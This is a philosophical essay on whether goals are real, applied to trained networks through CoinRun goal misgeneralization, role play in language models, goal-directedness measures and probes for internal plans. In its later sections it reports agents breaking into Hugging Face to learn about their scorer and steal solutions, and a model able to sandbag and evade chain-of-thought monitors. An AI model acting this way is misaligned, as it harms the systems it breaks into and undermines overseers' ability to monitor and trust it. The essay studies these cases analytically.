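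The judge would find the machine's replies as sensible as a person's. But Block argued that the machine understands nothing and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. The argument applies to goals too, since a robot could in principle be built the same way, with a stored movement for everything its sensors might ever detect. Block's argument implies that such a robot wouldn't want food, even if it went to the fridge whenever a hungry person would.

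Dennett replied that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge can choose between only ten sensible remarks at each of sixty turns. The machine then needs answers for 10⁶⁰ conversations, but the earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. (These figures are an illustration, not Dennett's.) Anything that converses this well must therefore generate its replies in a way that takes less storage. In *True Believers*, Dennett accordingly argued that we can attribute beliefs to a thing before we find representations inside it. We first discover that the intentional stance works on it, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations because of their role in guiding its behaviour.

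This reply works well against the worry that a real person might be a lookup table, but less well against Block. He claimed only that the machine is conceivable, and that this is enough to refute a behavioural definition of intelligence. Dennett was more interested in what we have reason to believe about real things than in definitions, so the two were partly answering different questions.

Small lookup tables do exist. A rat that presses a lever out of habit has, in effect, a table with one entry, which pairs the lever with pressing. Adams and Dickinson's test detects such a rat because it involves a change that the table doesn't cover. The jays passed a similar test with information they had never had to combine before. A bigger table could also let an animal pass, but each new combination the animal handles makes that explanation less plausible, and Dennett's point about size is decisive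 here.

### One mechanism or many patterns

Okasha thinks that a defender of objective goal-directedness has to find something inside goal-directed systems that unites them, most plausibly a representation of the goal that helps to cause the behaviour. If there is no such thing, or if it picks out the wrong processes, then on his view goal-directed processes aren't a natural kind and people project the unity onto them.

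Okasha argues for projection mainly by pointing to how varied the supposed examples are. They include an embryo's growth, tissue repair, foraging, a salmon's migration, a person writing an article and the running of an engine. An explanation of how a salamander regrows a leg does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream. The common feature may be that each process looks to us like something an agent would do or design on purpose. Okasha adds that general biology rarely uses the term "goal-directed", though he admits that this proves little, because biologists can attribute goals in other words. The ethologist David McFarland extended the suspicion to people, and held that natural selection has led us to believe, falsely, that our own actions have goals.

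Bedau considers a simpler form of projectivism, on which a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. He objects that organisms nobody has discovered presumably have goals too, and that caring about a marble doesn't give it one. Okasha's version avoids both objections. He can say that an undiscovered animal counts as goal-directed because it would strike us as purposeful if we saw it, and that a marble wouldn't.

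A mild realist can reject the choice Okasha offers, because the members of a class can lack a common mechanism even though each statement about them is a plain fact. Cyanide and curare are both poisons, but cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, while curare paralyses the muscles used for breathing. Chemists have no general theory of poisons, yet both substances kill people, and this would be true even if nobody had noticed.

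Okasha could answer that poisons at least share an effect, while goal-directed processes don't obviously share anything. For a mild realist, these processes are alike in that naming the goal improves on descriptions that leave it out, which has to be checked case by case. The marble fails this test, since "it rolls downhill" is as short as a description that names a goal and predicts as much. "The tadpole is turning into a frog" is a useful description, but adding that it wants to become one doesn't help us predict anything further. "The rat wants the pellets" is a better description than "the rat presses when it sees the lever", because only the first leads us to expect that the rat will press less once the pellets disgust it.

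Okasha objects to defining goals by behaviour because what a system actually does is compatible with many different goals. He grants that a definition could also include what the system would do in other circumstances, but he thinks it better to appeal directly to what is inside the system. The devaluation test suggests that the two approaches are closer than this implies, because it shows what the rat would do if the food lost its value and is also the best evidence that the rat represents the food.

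Dennett sees no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Okasha thinks this may well be true, and says it still allows clear cases on both sides. He also points out that if the line is sharp but makes no difference to behaviour, no behavioural experiment can find it. A mild realist would then have to choose only in the case of Block's machine, saying either that the machine has goals because the pattern is there in its behaviour, or that the pattern belongs to the programmers, whose choices explain every reply. The second answer seems better, but it requires looking at how the machine works and where its lookup table came from. A mild realist can accept that inner workings sometimes determine whose goal it is without requiring every goal to be represented internally.

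## What each reading implies for the goals of trained networks

Researchers can copy a neural network, look at every number inside it and test it in any situation they can build, which they can't do with an animal such as a plover. Studying networks should therefore show what practical difference it makes whether someone is a realist, an instrumentalist or a projectivist about goals.

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture from a video game, into an output, such as the next move, by doing arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first moves are useless. Engineers choose a training objective, which is the quantity that training should increase or reduce. The training algorithm then calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that quantity, and adjusts all the weights slightly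 to improve it. It repeats these steps many times. In reinforcement learning, the quantity is a reward that depends on the network's actions, and training makes the network more likely to repeat moves that led to more reward than expected.

### Training compared with selection

People often compare training with natural selection, with the network as the organism and the training objective as fitness. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the comparison to explain why a network may not pursue its training objective. Selection favoured our ancestors for their fitness, but people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. In the past, getting food was correlated with fitness, and eating gives feedback much sooner than having descendants does. A learner with limited experience can even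 become fitter by pursuing such a substitute than by pursuing fitness directly.

The comparison between natural selection and training fails in several places. Selection can only filter the mutations that happen to arise, while the gradient shows which changes would help. Training also alters the network that did badly, whereas selection replaces a badly adapted animal with the offspring of others. Sober's doubt about whether an uncle's early death can explain his nephew's traits therefore does not arise for training. Engineers write down the training objective in advance, but nobody did that for fitness, and the traits that selection favours can change with what the rest of the population is doing. It is safer to say that training pushes reward upwards than that selection pushes fitness upwards, at least when networks don't train against each other.

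Networks also don't have to reproduce. All of an animal's ancestors lived long enough to breed, which is a good reason to expect the animal to avoid danger. A network that plays a video game has no such ancestors, and continuing to exist brought it no reward beyond those in the game. Anyone who expects a network to have survival as a goal needs a different argument, such as that it can't achieve any other goal after someone switches it off.

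*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that every AI system is optimized for something, but may not itself optimize for anything. Training makes an image classifier produce few errors, but the classifier generally isn't searching for ways to make fewer. This is close to the distinction between having a function and having a goal. The paper calls the training algorithm the "base optimizer". It calls a trained network a "mesa-optimizer" if the network itself searches for options that score well by some standard, which may differ from the training objective.

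In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that a network trained by reinforcement learning need not come to want reward, because reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, we should ask what those computations were. A network that plays a game from pictures of the screen normally doesn't receive the reward as an input, and it could play perfectly without representing reward anywhere.

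### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so a network can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

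The researchers then put the coin in random places that the player could reach. The trained agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't.

Much of this would not have been clear from the score alone. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident, and the paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends.

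"Get the coin" and "go right" fitted the training levels equally well, much as pumping and thumping go together in hearts. Reward couldn't separate them either. Suppose that an agent which only runs right gets the coin in 55% of the levels where it lies in a random place, and that an agent which goes for the coin always gets it. If every training level has the coin at the end, both agents average 10 points. If 2% of the levels have it in a random place, the runner averages

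0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91.

This difference is under 1%, but it always favours the agent that goes for the coin, and it adds up over many training levels. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, 2% was indeed enough to greatly reduce the problem, and more variation reduced it further. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents could find the coin anywhere in the level even when its position in training had varied only within the last fifth.

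Running right and getting the coin diverge much as light and safety do for Wright's plankton. Training rewarded running right because it led to the coin, so getting the coin is arguably the function of the behaviour, even though the behaviour doesn't depend on where the coin is.

Besides "get the coin" and "go right", the agent's goal might have been to reach the tall wall at the end. To find out, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

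One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Nothing in its training made either choice correct. In another maze, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent even tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed its inventory.

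### Four readings of the same agent

Realists who require an inner representation, as Fodor did for beliefs, disagree with the other three groups about what all this is evidence of.

| Reading | Evidence of a goal | What a failed prediction shows | What to expect in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism with inner representations | A state inside the network that stands for the outcome and guides what the network does | The network has a different goal, or has this one and lacks the skill or information to reach it | Whatever the represented goal requires, within the network's abilities |
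| Mild realism | Naming the goal predicts varied behaviour better than an equally short description without it | A few failures are noise, but many mean that the pattern is a different one | The same pattern, if it has already held in cases unlike those that suggested it |
| Instrumentalism | None is needed beyond successful prediction | The attribution isn't useful in this setting | Nothing is guaranteed, so test again |
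| Projectivism | Apparent purpose is mainly evidence about the observer | The observer read in the wrong plan | The attribution is no guide, so study the mechanism |

A realist who looks for representations of goals has to show that a representation guides behaviour, as well as that it exists, as CoinRun illustrates. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate looks like an inner state that could represent a goal. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no detectable difference to it. But the estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the actor ran straight through. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic alone would have got it wrong. In this method the critic helps to train the actor, but the actor doesn't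 need it to choose a move.

For a mild realist, the result at the wall counts against saying that the agent wants to reach the end of the level, because it had arrived there and kept going. "It moves right and avoids whatever would stop it" is as short as any description that names a goal, and it predicts the same behaviour. The agent is like the bacterium that swims towards whatever its receptors detect. "It wants keys" is a better description of the agent in the maze, because it predicts a different detour in every new maze. But that agent also tries to collect pictures of keys, much as the frog snaps at dots, so even this description needs care.

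An instrumentalist can say that "it wants the coin" predicted the agent's behaviour well in training and stopped doing so when the coin moved, and that there is no further fact about which goal the agent had before. But the researchers changed only the levels, not the agent's weights, so the agent would also have run past a misplaced coin at the end of training. This seems to favour the realist, since it was true of the agent before anyone found it useful to know. The instrumentalist can still accept this fact and deny that the word "goal" adds anything to it.

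A projectivist will point out that people see purposes in moving triangles, and tend to see them in a small figure running past a coin too. That may be why "goal misgeneralization" is such a memorable name. This tendency doesn't affect the finding, because one can state it as a claim about where the figure goes.

### Predictions about what nobody has seen

Some arguments about AI risk rely on goals to predict behaviour that has never occurred. In these arguments, an advanced system with the wrong goal would pursue it by means nobody has observed, possibly to the point of human extinction. Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), doubted that Dennett's account of goals could support such arguments.

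Shah accepted that the intentional stance explains what people mean when they call something an agent. If "it is an agent" means only that treating it as one reliably predicts its behaviour, we have checked this only in situations that didn't involve human extinction. We can't argue that the predictions will stay reliable in a situation that does "because it is an agent", since that only repeats that they are reliable. Shah thought the argument needs something else, such as facts about how the system works inside, trends in how systems behave, or an analysis of which solutions training tends to find.

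jbkjr replied that one can require the predictions to hold in new kinds of situations before calling something an agent. He granted that one then needs further assumptions about the system to explain why they would hold, and Shah agreed.

CoinRun shows how much depends on those assumptions. An observer who had watched only the training levels could have predicted the agent's moves very well by assuming that it wanted the coin, but would have been wrong as soon as the coin moved. Millikan thought that an animal's history of selection gives us the missing reason to expect its rational behaviour to continue. The agent had a comparable history, since every reward it received was for a coin, but the observer couldn't have worked out from this history which of the two goals the agent had learned. It would have helped to know that networks tend to learn the easier goal. Shah's objection therefore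 seems right, and it applies equally to reassuring predictions. Good behaviour in every test so far is a weak reason to expect good behaviour in a very different situation, unless we know something about why the system behaved well.

A realist who has found a represented goal in a network is better placed than an instrumentalist to predict what the network will do in a new situation, but only if the representation still guides behaviour there. Dennett did not claim that the intentional stance would keep working in new situations, and *Grokking the Intentional Stance* notes that it can fail under unusual conditions.

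### Characters that a language model plays

Language models raise a problem that game-playing agents don't. Engineers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. To do that well, a model has to continue text written by people with all sorts of goals. Further training then turns it into an assistant.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we should think of a large language model as playing a character. We can then say that the character wants or believes something without saying so of the model. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has one in mind and answers accordingly. If you ask a model to reveal its object and then regenerate that answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier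 answers. On their account, the model never settled on an object and only kept its answers consistent.

A goal could be like that object. A reader of a single conversation will find a character who consistently wants something, but a second run from the same starting point might produce a character who wants something else. A mild realist can accept the first character's goal as a real pattern in that one conversation, but would want to find it across many conversations with different openings before attributing it to the model.

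Role play differs from projectivism because the character's goal helps to predict the next line. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that even a model that is only playing a character who wants to survive could do real harm if it had access to tools such as email. The role-play reading best fits a model trained only on text. Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards results whichever character produces them, and it may leave the model with tendencies that appear in every role. To find out whether it does, researchers have to vary the role and see which tendencies remain.

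### What OpenAI's agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's first account was that the agents did this to steal solutions to the test. A month later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the program that scored them worked.

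Both motives could lead to the same behaviour, as with the coin and the right-hand end. To choose between them, METR used the agents' chains of thought, the text they wrote to themselves as they worked. METR had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and tag every reason the agents seemed to have.

| Apparent reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
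| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so judging an agent's main motive usually means ranking the two. The analysts put the scorer first for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records first for roughly 30%. METR warns that the two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records to learn about the scorer. METR also had no time to check the tags carefully.

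What the agents believed is better evidence for METR's view. Many were confident that their task was impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to steal. They had also worked out how to produce the answer that would count as a pass, but thought a scorer would check how they had obtained it. According to METR, OpenAI's test included no such check, so they could simply have submitted the answer. Their interest in the scorer makes sense only given this false belief, so attributing the belief to them explains something that the facts alone don't. Von Bülow found no such benefit in attributing beliefs to Mother Nature.

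A mild realist can therefore accept that the agents wanted to know how the scorer worked. There may be no answer to whether they wanted this more than solutions, as in Dennett's example of Ella. METR couldn't run new tests to find out because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

Realists who require an inner representation should suspend judgement, because METR had the agents' words and actions but didn't examine the network's internal states, and its remit didn't include how the behaviour arose in training. An instrumentalist would ask which motive is more useful to attribute to the agents when trying to prevent a repeat. If agents are after solutions, developers should guard the solutions better. If they are after the scorer, it may help more to tell them how the scoring works and to remove the impossible tasks. A developer can do all of this, since neither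 approach takes much effort.

The projectivist has a stronger case here than with CoinRun. The agents learned to describe their own reasons from text written by people, and METR's analysts were language models. METR found that these analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also did the analysis. None of this shows that the attributed motive is wrong, but the analysts' agreement with the agents adds less support than agreement between independent witnesses would.

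The incident could be read as networks pursuing their training objective, since the scorer decides who passes. Turner's essay allows for this reading but suggests caution. Some agents wrote that what they were doing would help others and do nothing for their own score. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have had no reason to act this way. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain their behavior.

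### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought is still output, but it is more useful evidence of a model's goals than a confession after the fact, because the model writes it before acting and can use it to choose what to do. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* suggests that even people know their own desires partly by applying the intentional stance to themselves. If that is also true of a model, the reasons it writes are its interpretation of itself, which may be good or bad. A realist would want to know whether editing those reasons changes what the model does.

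METR's agents had little motive to disguise their reasoning. They expected a scorer to check their actions, but seemed not to expect it to read their chains of thought. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models shouldn't have learned to make them look good. Many of the agents wrote openly that they were doing something outside their task. This makes it more likely that they acted on the reasons they gave.

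That may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard tests of how much the reasoning reveals.

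Astra wasn't one of the agents that METR studied, so this doesn't undermine METR's judgement about July, but it does affect what the same method could establish about later models. An agent's written statement that it wants to trick the scorer will remain fairly good evidence, because the agent has little reason to invent such a motive, but we learn less than we used to when there is no such statement. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but a model that reveals less could also get fewer flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

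OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. The experiments on rats suggest one way, in which developers would tell some agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the final answer, give them a task they can solve, and see whether they still look for the scorer's code. Agents that seek information about the scorer only in order to pass should stop looking, just as the rats lost interest in the food that had made them ill. Agents that keep looking would be more like the ones that went on collecting keys after they had enough to open every chest.

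## How goals in networks are measured

Telling agents how the scorer works would test for one motive at a time. Several researchers have instead tried to define goal-directedness as a quantity they can calculate for any system. Their measures correspond closely to the philosophers' criteria. Some measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, as Dennett's account suggests. Others depend on what happens when an action has different effects, or on whether something inside the network represents a plan.

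### An agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018) turns the choice between Dennett's stances into a calculation. In its example, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. One explanation of its path is that the triangle is an agent, which is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes the best next step. The other is that it is a device, which follows a table that gives a move for each combination of what is in front of it and the direction it last moved. With 24 combinations and four moves, there are about 280 trillion possible tables.

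Each explanation gives the observed path a probability, averaged over all the balloons or tables and over different error rates. The two explanations start out equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the triangle is an agent. The same figures can be written as lengths, because the more probable a path is under an explanation, the fewer bits it takes to describe. The table below converts three of the published results into bits and adds the length of a plain list of moves, at two bits per step.

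| Path | Plain list | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 50 | 26 | 54 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 132 | 121 | 104 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 200 | 204 | 208 |

The device explanation is much more probable for the circles. It is also more probable when the triangle follows the walls, because "turn when there is a wall in front" describes this better than "it wants to avoid walls". The roundabout route is nearly twice as long as necessary, but the triangle still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation is about 940 times as probable as the device explanation.

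Neither explanation of the random path is shorter than the plain list, so by Dennett's test the path has no pattern. The calculation still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two answers. A high probability therefore shows only that one explanation is better than the other, and both may be poor.

The result also depends on which goals the researchers allow for. One triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then switch goals. When agents were limited to a single fixed goal, the agent explanation took 133 bits and the device explanation took 93. When agents were allowed to switch goals, the agent explanation took only 44 bits.

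Orseau and colleagues accept that whether something counts as an agent or a device depends on an observer's prior knowledge and language for describing devices. If that language is rich enough to express a program that works out the best route to a balloon, any agent can be redescribed as a device with a fixed increase in complexity. A realist can reply that this program still contains the goal, since the balloon is written into the "device". This seems right, but it means that someone has to decide which descriptions count as free of goals before the calculation starts.

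### Better than guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead. The researcher proposes a goal by giving each outcome a value. The calculation then considers agents that pursue this goal with every possible degree of skill. In a single decision, such an agent chooses an option of value v with a probability proportional to e^(βv), where β is its skill. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. The score is

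score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P_β(option chosen) − log₂(1/n)],

where n is the number of options and P_β is the probability that the agent with skill β gives to the option the system actually chose. If the system makes several decisions, their scores add up.

Suppose there are two options and the system takes the one that serves the goal 95% of the time. The best-fitting β also gives that option a probability of 95%, so the score is

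0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 1 ≈ 0.71 bits.

| Share of choices that serve the goal | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 |

(The paper uses natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69 instead of 1.) The score equals the saving per dot in Dennett's frames, with wrong choices in place of wrong dots. A system that avoids the goal 95% of the time also gets 0.71, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such systems a negative score.

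However, it is easy to predict behaviour better than random guessing does. A thermostat that always turns the boiler on when the room is cold gets the highest possible score for having a warm room as its goal, although a simple rule that mentions no goal predicts its behaviour equally well. Orseau and colleagues' comparison is stricter here, and makes the thermostat a borderline case.

The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. If these include goals about the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the maximum score, because one can say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. So it would be pointless to score a language model for goals about the text it writes. But if the researcher doesn't think of the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

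A goal that the system can't affect always scores zero. This rules out a stone that "wants" cheese, but also the salmon trying to reach a stream that has dried up. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a similar point about a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so the calculation can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about.

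Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese or just something to eat. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues partly answers this. In a small grid, they widened the target from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The score for "reach the target" fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it. But the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and the score for reaching those in particular stayed high, so the narrower goal predicted more of what the agent did. The objection remains when two goals predict the same choices in every case tested, as "flies" and "food" do for the frog.

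Another difficulty is telling means from ends. If an agent's choices affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its best score for a goal about tomorrow is at least as high as its best score for one about next week. MacDermott and colleagues proved this and consider it an advantage, because researchers can find evidence of goal-directedness without looking far ahead. But researchers also can't tell from the score whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

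### When actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system does, not what it would do in other circumstances.

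In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time. Heading left is now the better choice, with a probability of 0.70. If the mouse has had time to learn this and switches, it was choosing its direction for the effect. Dickinson had much the same idea when he required rats to be sensitive to the link between pressing and food.

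This method can also separate means from ends. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. Most networks trained by reinforcement learning are like the thermostat, because their weights no longer change after training. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished network.

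By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent has no goal of its own, and the goal of getting the coin belongs to its training. An evolving population of bees seems to qualify too, since its behaviour would change over generations if eating eggs had different effects on reproduction. That comes close to treating natural selection as an agent again, which brings back the problems with that view. The definition is better read as a test of whether something responds to consequences, which selection does, than of whether it has one overall goal. A language model may pass this test without further training, because people can tell it in the prompt that an action now has a different effect.

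Even the number of agents in a system can depend on how closely one looks. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system with an actor and a critic, like the one that learned CoinRun. In their model, the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's advice, and the critic's only goal is to predict the reward correctly. Neither has the goal of getting a high reward, but the two together do when they are modelled as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. Gardner took the same view of a white blood cell and the body it belongs to.

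The proof that the method correctly identifies agents and their goals assumes that the experimenter can change every relevant cause and effect, and that agents always respond in the best possible way. No real animal or network always responds that way. A mouse that fails to switch may be acting from habit, or it may not have understood the ice.

### Ability and effort

A system can also get a low score because it lacks the skill to achieve its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate goals from skill by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. Their formula is

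score = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could out of two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 cm. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it just to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated which towers it would build if it measured equally well in the full task.

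Two blocks picked at random from five have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have an average total of about 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.4 cm. Its score is then (16.4 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.61.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 and found that most didn't use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its measuring skill allowed.

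Much more capable models have since replaced all eight, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. One finding that may last longer is that the models ranked in roughly the same order in all four main tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about a model. To check whether the longer conversation was to blame, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the separate steps one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

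It is less clear that a low score shows a lack of effort, because the formula measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model with a strong goal of its own could therefore score badly. For example, developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that trained goal very well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how animals balance a task against the need to save energy.

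### Consistent preferences

Researchers can also ask a model which outcomes it prefers and look for goals in its answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tests whether a model's choices across many scenarios fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such function exists if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, on average.

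The paper reports that more capable models have more consistent preferences, and concludes that models are forming value systems of their own. It also tests whether models value a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability, as a rational agent would.

A consistent set of preferences passes Dennett's test for a real pattern, because it can be described in fewer bits than a full list of the choices. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, so listing the choice in each pair takes 4,950 bits. If the choices follow a single ranking, about 525 bits are enough to state it. The ranking also predicts the answers to questions that nobody has asked.

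But this pattern is in the model's stated preferences. A more capable model is also better at writing what a consistent person would write, so greater consistency could reflect more skilful role-play. A model could also rank saving lives above everything else in a questionnaire and still measure each block only once when given a task. To show that the preferences are goals, researchers would have to find that they also predict what the model does when it has a task and tools, whichever role it is playing.

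### Plans inside a network

The strongest evidence for an inner representation comes from a network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. "Model-free" means that its designers didn't give it a simulator of the game for trying out moves in advance.

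The researchers first used probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, and found concepts that would be useful for planning. They then examined how the network formed its plans and found that the process resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. Finally, they altered the plans inside the network, and its behaviour changed. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to play better when it had more time to compute.

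This is the kind of evidence a realist like Fodor asks for, because the inner state both represents what the network will do and helps cause it. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate looked like a represented goal but didn't control the actor.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied similar methods to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a text map of a maze and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map didn't significantly affect its performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout.

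However, when the maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. "It wants to reach the goal square" therefore describes the model well, with the systematic exception that keys distract it.

A probe could reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity with about 70% accuracy. It tended to blur the positions of the model and the goal, but its best guess for each was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. The researchers then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its internal representation of the maze. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The figure was 88% in fairly open mazes but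 only 37% in the most closed ones. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because there are only four possible moves and about a quarter of them would be right by chance even on an unrelated map.

Another probe predicted the model's next moves. Before the model started to reason in writing, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, it was much better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting sequences of five or more moves.

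Arghal and colleagues have much weaker evidence than Bush and colleagues that these representations guide behaviour. They altered the model's internal activity to represent the goal or the model itself on a different square. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer of the network, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect, so the model may not be using the information that the probes can read there.

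A map with the goal square marked on it is also more like a belief than a desire, since someone who wanted to avoid the square would need the same map. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes a project that would have to tell beliefs from desires, because it aims to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that the door is locked or wanting it to be open. The probe finds what the attitude is about, but the researchers still infer from the model's moves that it is trying to reach the square.

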